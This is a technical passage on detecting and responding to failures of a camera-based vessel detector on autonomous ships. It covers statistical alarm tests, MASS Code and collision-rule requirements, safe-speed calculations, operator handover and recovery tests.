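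Two networks can both be wrong about the same image even when both are highly certain. When Gottschalk and colleagues sorted their images by how certain the networks were, the correlation between the networks' errors was 0.99 or 1.0 in the most certain eighth and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least certain eighth. Errors were presumably rare in the most certain eighth, but when one network was wrong there, the other nearly always was too.

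Persistence checks use the fact that a real vessel doesn't keep disappearing and reappearing. If the detector misses a vessel independently in each image with probability $m$, the chance that three successive images give a detection, a miss and another detection is

$$m(1-m)^2$$

The flicker rate is 8% at a miss rate of 10% and 14% at 40%, but it falls to 1% at 90% and to zero when the detector misses everything. A low flicker rate therefore doesn't prove that the detector is working. The program should also count detections that vanish in open water, where no land or other vessel could hide them. This could reveal a sudden failure even if the only object in view is a kayak that radar can't detect.

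#### Buoys and lighthouses as test targets

The program can use a charted buoy to test both the lens and the detector. It projects the buoy's position into the image, waits until the buoy should be large enough to detect, and records a hit or a miss. Radar can often confirm that the buoy is still in place. The program needs a separate baseline miss rate for buoys.

Small buoys leave little time for a test. With the earlier 60° camera and a 16-pixel minimum, a buoy 3 m wide becomes testable at roughly 300 to 400 m. If the ship passes 150 m from it at 12 knots, the buoy leaves the side of the image about ten seconds after becoming testable. That is enough for one trial, and a long buoyed channel provides many. If a working detector misses 5% of buoys, seven successive misses would trigger the quiet-water alarm described earlier. A lighthouse is larger and stays in view longer, but because it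 is a single object, it counts as only one encounter.

### Combining the monitors

Comparing the camera with radar and AIS measures the detector's misses, whereas the image monitors measure conditions, such as an unusual sunset, that may or may not cause misses. But only the image monitors provide any information on an empty sea.

The taxonomy in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* also assigns different monitors to different faults. It recommends comparing sensors to find misalignment, monitoring each sensor separately for hardware and weather problems, and checking timestamps and image sequences for software faults. For a ship, a reasonable combination would be:

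- on every image, tests for frozen frames, contrast, blur and the horizon;
- every hour and after each software update, a set of stored images with known vessels, which the live detector has to find;
- whenever contacts or charted objects are in range, the disagreement check and the buoy tests;
- in the background, confidence, persistence and unfamiliar-input measures, kept mainly to help explain an alarm.

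Testing with the stored images takes few resources and can reveal a bad update or a raised minimum score in mid-ocean. It can't reveal a dirty lens, so the image-quality tests are also needed. An unfamiliar-input warning should be treated as a sign that earlier test results may no longer apply. It isn't enough on its own to declare the camera faulty, because unfamiliar input can be harmless.

### Reporting "not tested"

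If a display can show only "healthy" or "degraded", neither is correct when the sea is empty. The program needs a third status, "not tested", which should be the initial status whenever the system is switched on.

The designer has to decide how much evidence is enough to change the status from "not tested" to "tested". One rule is to show "tested" if the camera missed no more than two of the latest 30 separate contacts. A camera that misses 20% of ships would pass 4% of the time, while a healthy one that misses 5% would pass 81% of the time. If the camera fails this test without triggering an alarm, the status stays at "not tested" until more contacts arrive. Collecting 30 contacts takes nine minutes at 200 an hour and two and a half hours at 12 an hour.

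The evidence also needs to expire. If it expires after six hours, a ship that meets one vessel an hour will never reach "tested". This is correct, because the lens could have changed since most of those encounters. Heavy spray, a change from day to night or a software update should also return the status to "not tested".

A single status for the whole camera can still mislead. Checking the camera against thirty ships on the port side reveals little about salt on the starboard side of the lens, and checking it against ships with AIS reveals little about whether it can detect kayaks. A useful display for a ship in mid-ocean might read "Image clear, horizon visible. Software test passed 20 minutes ago. Ships: not tested for 9 hours. Small craft: not tested."

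## What the ship should do after an alarm

When the check raises an alarm, the camera detector may have been missing ships for half an hour, or it may be working normally, since many alarms can be false. The ship should therefore start with responses that cause little disruption if the alarm is wrong. It can take more disruptive steps if the evidence grows or if it is in water where missing a boat would be dangerous.

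### Six responses and when they start and end

The table uses the warning and action limits from the worked CUSUM example, for busy water and quiet water in that order.

| Response | Start when | End when |
|---|---|---|
| Log the evidence | always on | never |
| Treat the camera as suspect | the total reaches 5, or an image-quality test fails | the camera passes a recovery test |
| Alert the operator | the total reaches 9.9 or 7.1 | the operator has recorded a cause or an inspection |
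| Slow down and pass other ships at a greater distance | the total reaches 14.5 or 11.7; at the warning limit in poor visibility or near small craft | the camera recovers, or a human look-out replaces it |
| Hand over control | the next part of the route needs the camera, and an operator has time to take over | the camera recovers and the operator hands control back |
| Enter a fallback state | the ship leaves its Operational Envelope (OE) | the ship is back inside its OE and the master agrees |

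A limit of 5 guarantees a mean of only about 150 contacts between false starts, or 45 minutes in busy water. That would be far too often for an audible alert, but marking the camera as suspect is silent, and its main drawback is that a few more wave echoes stay on the display.

Some faults justify an alert regardless of the totals. If the stored-image test fails after a software update, or if the picture freezes, there is no reason to wait for ships to appear before alerting someone.

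### When the camera reports nothing

Collision-avoidance software may use an empty camera picture as evidence that the water is clear. Suppose radar shows a faint echo half a mile ahead, and the chance that it is a boat and not a wave is $q$. If the camera misses a share $m$ of such boats and never mistakes a wave for one, the chance that a boat is there after the camera reports nothing is

$$P(\text{boat}) = \frac{q\,m}{q\,m + 1 - q}$$

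If $q = 50\%$ and a healthy camera that misses 10% of boats detects nothing at the echo, the chance that the echo is a boat falls to 9%, and the software might reasonably drop it. If the camera is missing 60% of boats, the chance is still 38%, and if it is blind, the chance stays at 50%.

Once the camera is suspect, an empty image should no longer count against a contact. In a tracker, the designer can arrange this by setting the camera's chance of detection to zero, as Larsen and Mathiassen did for lidar beyond its range. The software should also restore any recent radar tracks that it dropped because the camera did not confirm them, since even in busy water it may have relied on a bad camera for about 26 minutes before the alarm.

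Detections from a suspect camera are still useful. A detector that misses half the boats may be right about the ones it reports, and ignoring a real boat is usually worse than avoiding a false one. If the bearing residual caused the alarm, however, the software should not use the camera's bearings to place a detected object, although a shifted camera still shows that something is there.

### Degraded state or fallback state

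Under the MASS Code, the same camera failure can have different consequences on two ships. If the camera detector finds that it has left its Operational Design Domain (ODD) (paragraph 8.3.2.2), but the ship can still operate within its Operational Envelope (OE), the ship is only in a degraded state (8.3.3). If the ship leaves its OE, it should enter a predefined fallback state (8.4.1).

If the camera fails on a coaster on a clear afternoon, an officer on the bridge can replace it by looking out of the window, so the ship is in a degraded state. An uncrewed ship of the same size, passing a yacht harbour, may have no other way to find small boats. It has to enter a fallback state unless its OE allows for a failed camera there. The designer decides this in advance by listing the combinations of failed channels, visibility and traffic that the ship can tolerate. IMO's framework for describing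 an OE suggests limits of this kind, such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles.

The model form for the ship's safety record has one column for the conditions for entering each fallback state and another for the response. An entry for the uncrewed ship might read as follows.

| Conditions of entry | Predefined response |
|---|---|
| Camera suspect, nobody on board, within 5 miles of the coast, no operator in control after 3 minutes | Slow to 5 knots using radar and AIS, go to the waiting area, notify the operator and master |

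The procedure for entering and leaving a fallback state should be testable (8.4.2), which rules out vague instructions such as "proceed with caution". Depending on the risk assessment, the ship should have more than one independent fallback available during normal operation (8.4.4). A plan to anchor wherever the camera finds free space would still depend on the failed camera. If the ship leaves its OE and no fallback state works, contingency plans apply (8.5).

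The Code's wording is not quite consistent. Paragraph 9.6.2 uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps operating at reduced performance, which sounds more like a degraded state. *Risk analysis procedure for autonomous ships*, from Japan's ship technology research association (JSTRA), differs again, using "fallback" for countermeasures when an automated or remote system cannot work properly, whether or not the whole ship is in trouble. A designer working from several documents should therefore define the terms in the ship's own documentation.

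According to the examples in paragraph 13.4.1, an alert is due when a critical system "exceeds or is about to exceed" its ODD. A CUSUM is poor at detecting that a system is about to exceed its ODD, because it finds a degradation only after the detector has missed ships. Falling contrast or a disappearing horizon can give earlier warning.

Under the Code, ships should also keep electronic logs for at least 30 days (9.10.2), in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions (9.10.4). For the camera check, this means storing the raw lists, the CUSUM total, the limits in force, each response and any operator override. Thirty days is only 720 hours, far fewer than the designer needs to prove the false-alarm rate, so improving the check will require keeping the data much longer.

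The Code does not set a disagreement threshold, an acceptable miss rate or a test length, so the designer has to justify the chosen values to the flag state.

### What IMO and the class societies add

The Code has applied to cargo ships since 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's committee report, several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force.

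In May the committee ran out of time to discuss how to collect experience with the Code, and deferred the discussion to its next session, MSC 112. That session had not taken place as of 5 December 2026, and IMO's invitation, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), lists its dates as 14 to 18 December. The draft tasks for the session's working group include a reporting template and specifications for a data repository. Neither would set a threshold, but if the template included camera miss rates and false alarms, designers would eventually have figures from other ships to compare with their own.

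Classification societies write technical rules for ships and check that ships comply with them. One of them, DNV, has offered class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships since 1 January 2025, and describes its approach as deliberately flexible. Vogler, Sames and colleagues at DNV write that the notations cover navigation, machinery, safety functions and operations specific to the ship's task. Each notation also specifies the mode of operation and where the ship is controlled from. Earlier projects relied on case-by-case approval, which led to inconsistent safety expectations.

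These labels help a camera designer mainly by making clear who or what takes over when the detector fails. A separate DNV guideline, DNV-CG-0264, covers the evidence and builds on an IMO circular about approving alternative designs. The MASS Code's approval process follows the same circular, so one well-documented argument for the alarm threshold should work for both.

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) studied a short-route passenger ship, a short-sea cargo ship and an ocean-going cargo ship. It described the boundaries at which each ship moves from a normal to an abnormal state, and then to a safer "Minimum Risk Condition", and combined those boundaries with the tasks the operator has to perform. Doing the same for the camera would be useful because it would show when a plan requires the operator to react before the alarm can have sounded.

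### Matching speed to detection range

If the ship can no longer detect a small boat until it is close, it has to be able to stop or turn in a shorter distance. In *Real-Time Controlled Safety Metric for Use in Autonomous Systems of Safety Relevance*, Shyshova, Jiang and Söffker (2025) automatically limit the speed of a simulated inland cargo vessel 110 m long. For each type of weather, they find the greatest distance at which lidar, radar and camera together detect an object with 90% probability, and keep the speed low enough for the vessel to stop within that distance.

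| Weather | Detection horizon | Permitted speed | Distance travelled while slowing from the clear-weather speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 452 m | 6.36 m/s | none |
| Rain | 270 m | 5.86 m/s | 36 m |
| Fog | 221 m | 5.14 m/s | 83 m |

While slowing down, the vessel exceeds the new speed limit for about 6 seconds in rain and 14 in fog. The researchers suggest a weather warning so that the vessel can slow down earlier.

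Fog halves the detection horizon but lowers the permitted speed by only 19%, apparently because something other than stopping distance, perhaps the vessel's top speed, sets the clear-weather limit. Both slowing distances correspond to a deceleration of about 0.085 m/s². At that rate, the vessel would stop from 6.36 m/s in about 240 m, little more than half the clear-weather horizon.

The larger problem is how the study combines the sensors. If $P_l$, $P_r$ and $P_c$ are the detection probabilities of lidar, radar and camera, the combined value is

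$$B = \frac{P_l P_r P_c}{P_l P_r P_c + (1-P_l)(1-P_r)(1-P_c)}$$

Three sensors that each detect 67.5% of objects have a combined detection rate of 90% if their errors are independent. If all three miss the same objects, the ship detects only 67.5% of objects at the supposed 90% horizon.

Shyshova and colleagues also treat detection probability as interchangeable with precision, the share of a sensor's reports that are correct. But a detector that finds 90 of 100 boats and also reports 60 that don't exist has a detection probability of 90% and a precision of 60%.

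If the formula uses detection probabilities, a failed sensor can lower the combined value even when the other sensors work as well as before. If lidar and radar each detect 90% of objects and the camera detects 50%, the combined value is 99%. It falls to 45% if the camera detects only 1%, and to zero if the camera is blind. This errs towards slowing down, but it could stop a ship that still has two good sensors. After a camera alarm, the program should leave the camera out of the formula altogether.

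The horizons are rough because the researchers read the detection data off graphs in other publications, whose tests may have used different objects and distances, and used a braking calculation they describe as idealised. The figures of 452, 270 and 221 m illustrate the method and should not be used as limits for a real vessel.

The principle can still be applied with a ship's own measurements. If the remaining channels reliably detect the smallest relevant object at distance $D$, the ship takes $\tau$ seconds to begin braking and then slows at a constant rate $a$, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

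$$v = -a\tau + \sqrt{a^2\tau^2 + 2aD}$$

The camera in the earlier example detected a 10 m boat at 1,150 m. For a ship with $a = 0.03$ m/s² and $\tau = 30$ seconds, that distance allows a speed of 14.5 knots. If radar alone detects the boat reliably only at 500 m, the limit falls to 9 knots. Both limits assume that the boat is stationary. A boat coming towards the ship uses up part of the distance, so the limit has to be lower where small craft move fast.

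When visible weather is the cause, the ship should lower its speed limit without waiting for the CUSUM. The simulated vessel would travel almost 10 km in the 26 minutes the test takes to find a moderate degradation. A visibility sensor or the image-quality tests can lower the limit within seconds, and the disagreement check can then catch failures that they miss.

Keeping a greater distance from other ships allows more time to react when one of them turns. Radar takes several sweeps to show a turn, whereas a working camera may show the ship's changing outline sooner. At a closing speed of 12 knots, an extra half mile adds two and a half minutes. The extra distance doesn't help with a kayak that doesn't appear on camera, radar or AIS. To protect kayaks, the ship can only slow down or choose a route away from beaches and yacht harbours.

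### Collision rules 5, 6 and 19

The MASS Code requires autonomous ships to follow the 1972 collision regulations, and three of the rules bear directly on a failed camera.

Rule 5, the look-out rule mentioned earlier, applies at all times. People may disagree about whether a camera can provide look-out by sight on an uncrewed ship, but it is much harder to argue that a camera known to be failing does. A crewed ship can meet the rule by posting a person, while an uncrewed one needs whatever substitute its flag state has accepted.

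Rule 6 requires a safe speed, at which the ship can take effective action and stop within a distance suited to the conditions. The factors it lists include visibility, traffic density, the ship's stopping distance and the limitations of its radar. One listed factor is that radar may not detect small vessels and floating objects at an adequate range. A ship that keeps its speed after losing its camera is relying on radar to detect them.

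Rule 19 covers ships that are not in sight of one another in or near restricted visibility, such as fog or heavy rain. They must travel at a safe speed for the visibility, and power-driven ships must have their engines ready for immediate manoeuvre. A ship that detects another by radar alone must judge whether a close-quarters situation is developing and, if so, act in ample time. As far as possible, it should avoid turning to port for a ship forward of its beam, unless it is overtaking that ship. If it hears a fog signal that seems to come from ahead, or can't avoid a close-quarters situation with a ship ahead, it must normally slow to the minimum speed at which it can hold its course, and stop if necessary.

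When salt on the lens sets off the alarm on a clear day, other crews can still see the ship and will expect it to follow the rules for vessels in sight of one another, not Rule 19. Under those rules, one ship in a crossing encounter usually gives way and the other must at first keep its course and speed. If the software slows the ship because of a camera alarm when the ship must hold its speed, it breaks that rule and may confuse the ship that is giving way. Unless there is immediate danger, the software should wait until the encounter is over or slow the ship before the next one begins.

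### When stopping is more dangerous

Stopping isn't always the smartest action for a ship with a failing camera. Porathe makes this argument about lost communications in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, and the same reasoning applies to a lost camera. The European MUNIN project on uncrewed ships first proposed stopping when a ship loses contact with shore. But in mid-ocean, with no other ship within 30 nautical miles, a ship might as well carry on for a while. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it could check for ships coming up on its starboard quarter, leave the traffic lane and only then stop or anchor, while broadcasting a radio message and showing the right signals.

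Suppose a ship is making 12 knots in a traffic lane, and another is a mile behind it making 15 knots. The second ship will take 20 minutes to catch up, which is plenty of time to overtake. If the first ship stops, the second will cover that mile in four minutes. A stopped ship also loses most of its ability to steer. If wind and current carry it at 2 knots towards rocks a mile away, it will run aground in half an hour.

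Even a small reduction in speed can cause a collision. Suppose another ship is crossing at right angles and due to pass half a mile astern. If the camera-impaired ship slows from 12 to 9 knots ten minutes before the other ship crosses its track, it loses half a mile and both ships reach the crossing point at the same time. The software should therefore test a planned change of speed against every radar and AIS track before making it. Under the MASS Code, avoiding action should not create another situation with intolerable risk (16.4.3).

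The right response to one alarm therefore varies with the water and with who is on board.

| Situation | At the warning limit | At the action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Open ocean, clear, no ships near | inspect images, plan a lens cleaning | continue with the camera suspect |
| Coast, clear, officer on the bridge | officer keeps look-out by eye | the same, and slower near small craft |
| Coast, fog or darkness, nobody on board | slow to suit the radar range | operator takes over, or fallback state |
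| Traffic lane, nobody on board | keep pace with the lane, alert operator | leave the lane at a planned point, then slow |
| Harbour approach, nobody on board | delay entry | hold in a waiting area outside |

### Handing over to an operator

A remote operator can take over only after understanding what is around the ship. Under the MASS Code, the operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" for this (8.7.4), but the Code doesn't define "ample time" in minutes. Porathe suggests designing for decisions that lie 1 to 10 minutes ahead and leaving split-second decisions to the software. These figures are design targets from a concept paper without user tests, so they don't show how quickly an operator would understand a crowded radar picture at night.

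An operator could easily need more time to respond than the ship has. In the earlier example, a ship approaching a 10 m boat at 20 knots covers the camera's whole reliable range in under two minutes. Waiting for an operator also lowers the safe speed. For the ship with the 500 m radar range, it falls from 9 knots to 5.7 if the ship takes 120 seconds to react instead of 30. The software should therefore start slowing the ship first and ask for help as it slows.

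Porathe describes the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, as a warning about sudden handovers. When ice blocked all three airspeed probes, the automatic system handed control of a fully automated flight to a relatively inexperienced pilot. The crew could not make sense of the instrument readings. A shore operator who has not handled a ship for months may be in a similar position, because skills fade when people only supervise.

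To prevent this, Porathe wants the software always to have a plan and to begin carrying it out while the operator decides whether to override it. A special display would open with the alarm and show the current situation, what the software plans to do and simple controls for intervening. A timer would count down to the operator's deadline for deciding. The display depends on a correct diagnosis. If the software reports a camera fault when the radar is faulty, the operator loses time on the wrong information. The display should therefore show the whole diagnosis set described earlier instead of naming a single channel.

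How much handover helps depends on the cause of the failure. After a bad software update, the video is still good, and a person ashore may easily see a trawler that the detector missed. If salt covers the lens, the operator gets the same blurred picture as the detector. The operator can still apply human judgement to the radar and AIS data, but handover does not restore the visual look-out. A second camera, a spray nozzle for the lens or someone on board with binoculars would help more.

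A designer can measure the handover time in a simulator. Operators work on another task until a camera alarm sounds, then identify the dangerous contacts and choose an action. The ship's limits should be based on the time within which nearly all operators do this correctly, because about half of them would take longer than the average. The test should include several ships and some false alarms, since operators who expect every alarm to be real will react faster than those who have just dismissed a few false ones.

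### Keeping the number of alerts down

In the MUNIN project, one operator would monitor up to six ships. If each of six ships gave one false camera warning per 100 hours, the operator would get one about every 17 hours. If each ship instead ran ten separate tests with that false-alarm rate, and their false alarms rarely coincided, the operator would get one every 1.7 hours, or nearly five in an eight-hour watch. The operator would also get engine, cargo and communication alerts.

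One dirty lens can trip the miss-rate, contrast, horizon and buoy tests. The MASS Code recommends raising no more than one alert per situation where practicable, and minimising the total number of alerts, especially high-priority ones (13.3). The program should therefore combine the camera tests into one alert and keep the details on a second screen. Alerts should also explain the consequences well enough for the operator to choose an action, for example "Forward camera missing ships to starboard since about 14:10. Radar and AIS normal. Slowing to 9 knots. Check lens." rather than "Camera fault 117".

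Some responses don't need an alert. The software can silently log a brief rise in disagreement or mark the camera as suspect, and display the status. In mid-ocean with no traffic, a warning can wait until the next routine check of the ship.

When several ships show the same problem, the control centre can add up their evidence and find the fault much sooner than a single ship could. For example, if six ships receive a detector update on Monday and three start missing fishing boats on Tuesday, the evidence from each ship may still be below its own alarm limit. Under the Code, abnormal conditions affecting more than one autonomous ship should count as alarms (13.4.4), the most urgent treatment this check would normally need.

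### When the camera may be trusted again

A drop in the CUSUM total below its limit shows only that the camera has recently missed fewer ships. The camera should pass a recovery test suited to the cause of the alarm before the software relies on an empty picture again.

| Cause | Evidence needed before the camera returns to normal use |
|---|---|
| Salt or dirt | lens cleaned, contrast and horizon normal, new contacts detected |
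| Glare or fog | conditions have passed, new contacts detected in the affected part of the image |
| Bad software update | old version restored or new one corrected, stored images passed, new contacts detected |
| Shifted mount | camera realigned, bearing residual back to normal |
| Unfamiliar type of vessel | detector retrained and tested on that type; until then, a permanent limit on its use |
| No cause found | a longer test, and an inspection at the next port |

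The requirement for new contacts can use the CUSUM scores with their signs reversed. After cleaning or repair, each ship the detector reports adds 0.172 to a recovery total, and each miss subtracts 1.386. The total starts at zero and may go negative. If recovery requires a total of $\ln 100$, or 4.6, a camera that still misses 20% of ships has at most a 1% chance of ever passing.

A camera needs at least 27 contacts to pass the test, and only if it misses none of them. A healthy camera that misses 5% of ships needs about 49 contacts on average, which take 15 minutes in busy water and four hours in quiet water. A slightly degraded camera that misses 10% will usually still pass eventually, so if a ship's safety argument depends on a lower miss rate, the test has to be designed around that rate.

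Confidence in the camera after a pass also depends on what happened before the test. If the crew found and removed salt and think it 90% likely that the camera is now healthy, a pass raises the odds that it is healthy to 900 to 1. If the crew found and changed nothing and put the chance at 10%, the same pass gives odds of about 11 to 1. Those odds may be enough to end a warning, but they are weak grounds for letting an uncrewed ship resume full speed past a yacht harbour. When alarms keep returning without a known cause, the ship should keep treating the camera as suspect until someone has examined it in port.

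The software may be able to rely on the camera again for only some types of vessel. If all 49 contacts were merchant ships, it can use the camera for merchant ships while keeping the lower speed limit near small craft. Checking the camera against a test boat, or against buoys similar in size to small craft, can provide some of the missing evidence about small craft.

Under the MASS Code, qualified people should verify the cause of a fault and correct it (15.3), and systems should restart safely after maintenance, with time allowed for rebooting (15.2). Cleaning a lens should need no more than a log entry, but major modifications need an additional survey. The Code's examples of major modifications include updates that may affect a software system's compatibility, security or stability (5.2.2.4). A retrained detector may well count as one, so the owner should agree with the flag state beforehand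 which updates need a survey.

The software should not restore the camera in the middle of an encounter, because contacts might appear or vanish on the display just as someone is deciding which way to turn. Once the nearest ship is past and clear, the software can return the camera to normal use, and then the ship can speed up. If an operator has taken control, the operator should decide when to give it back.
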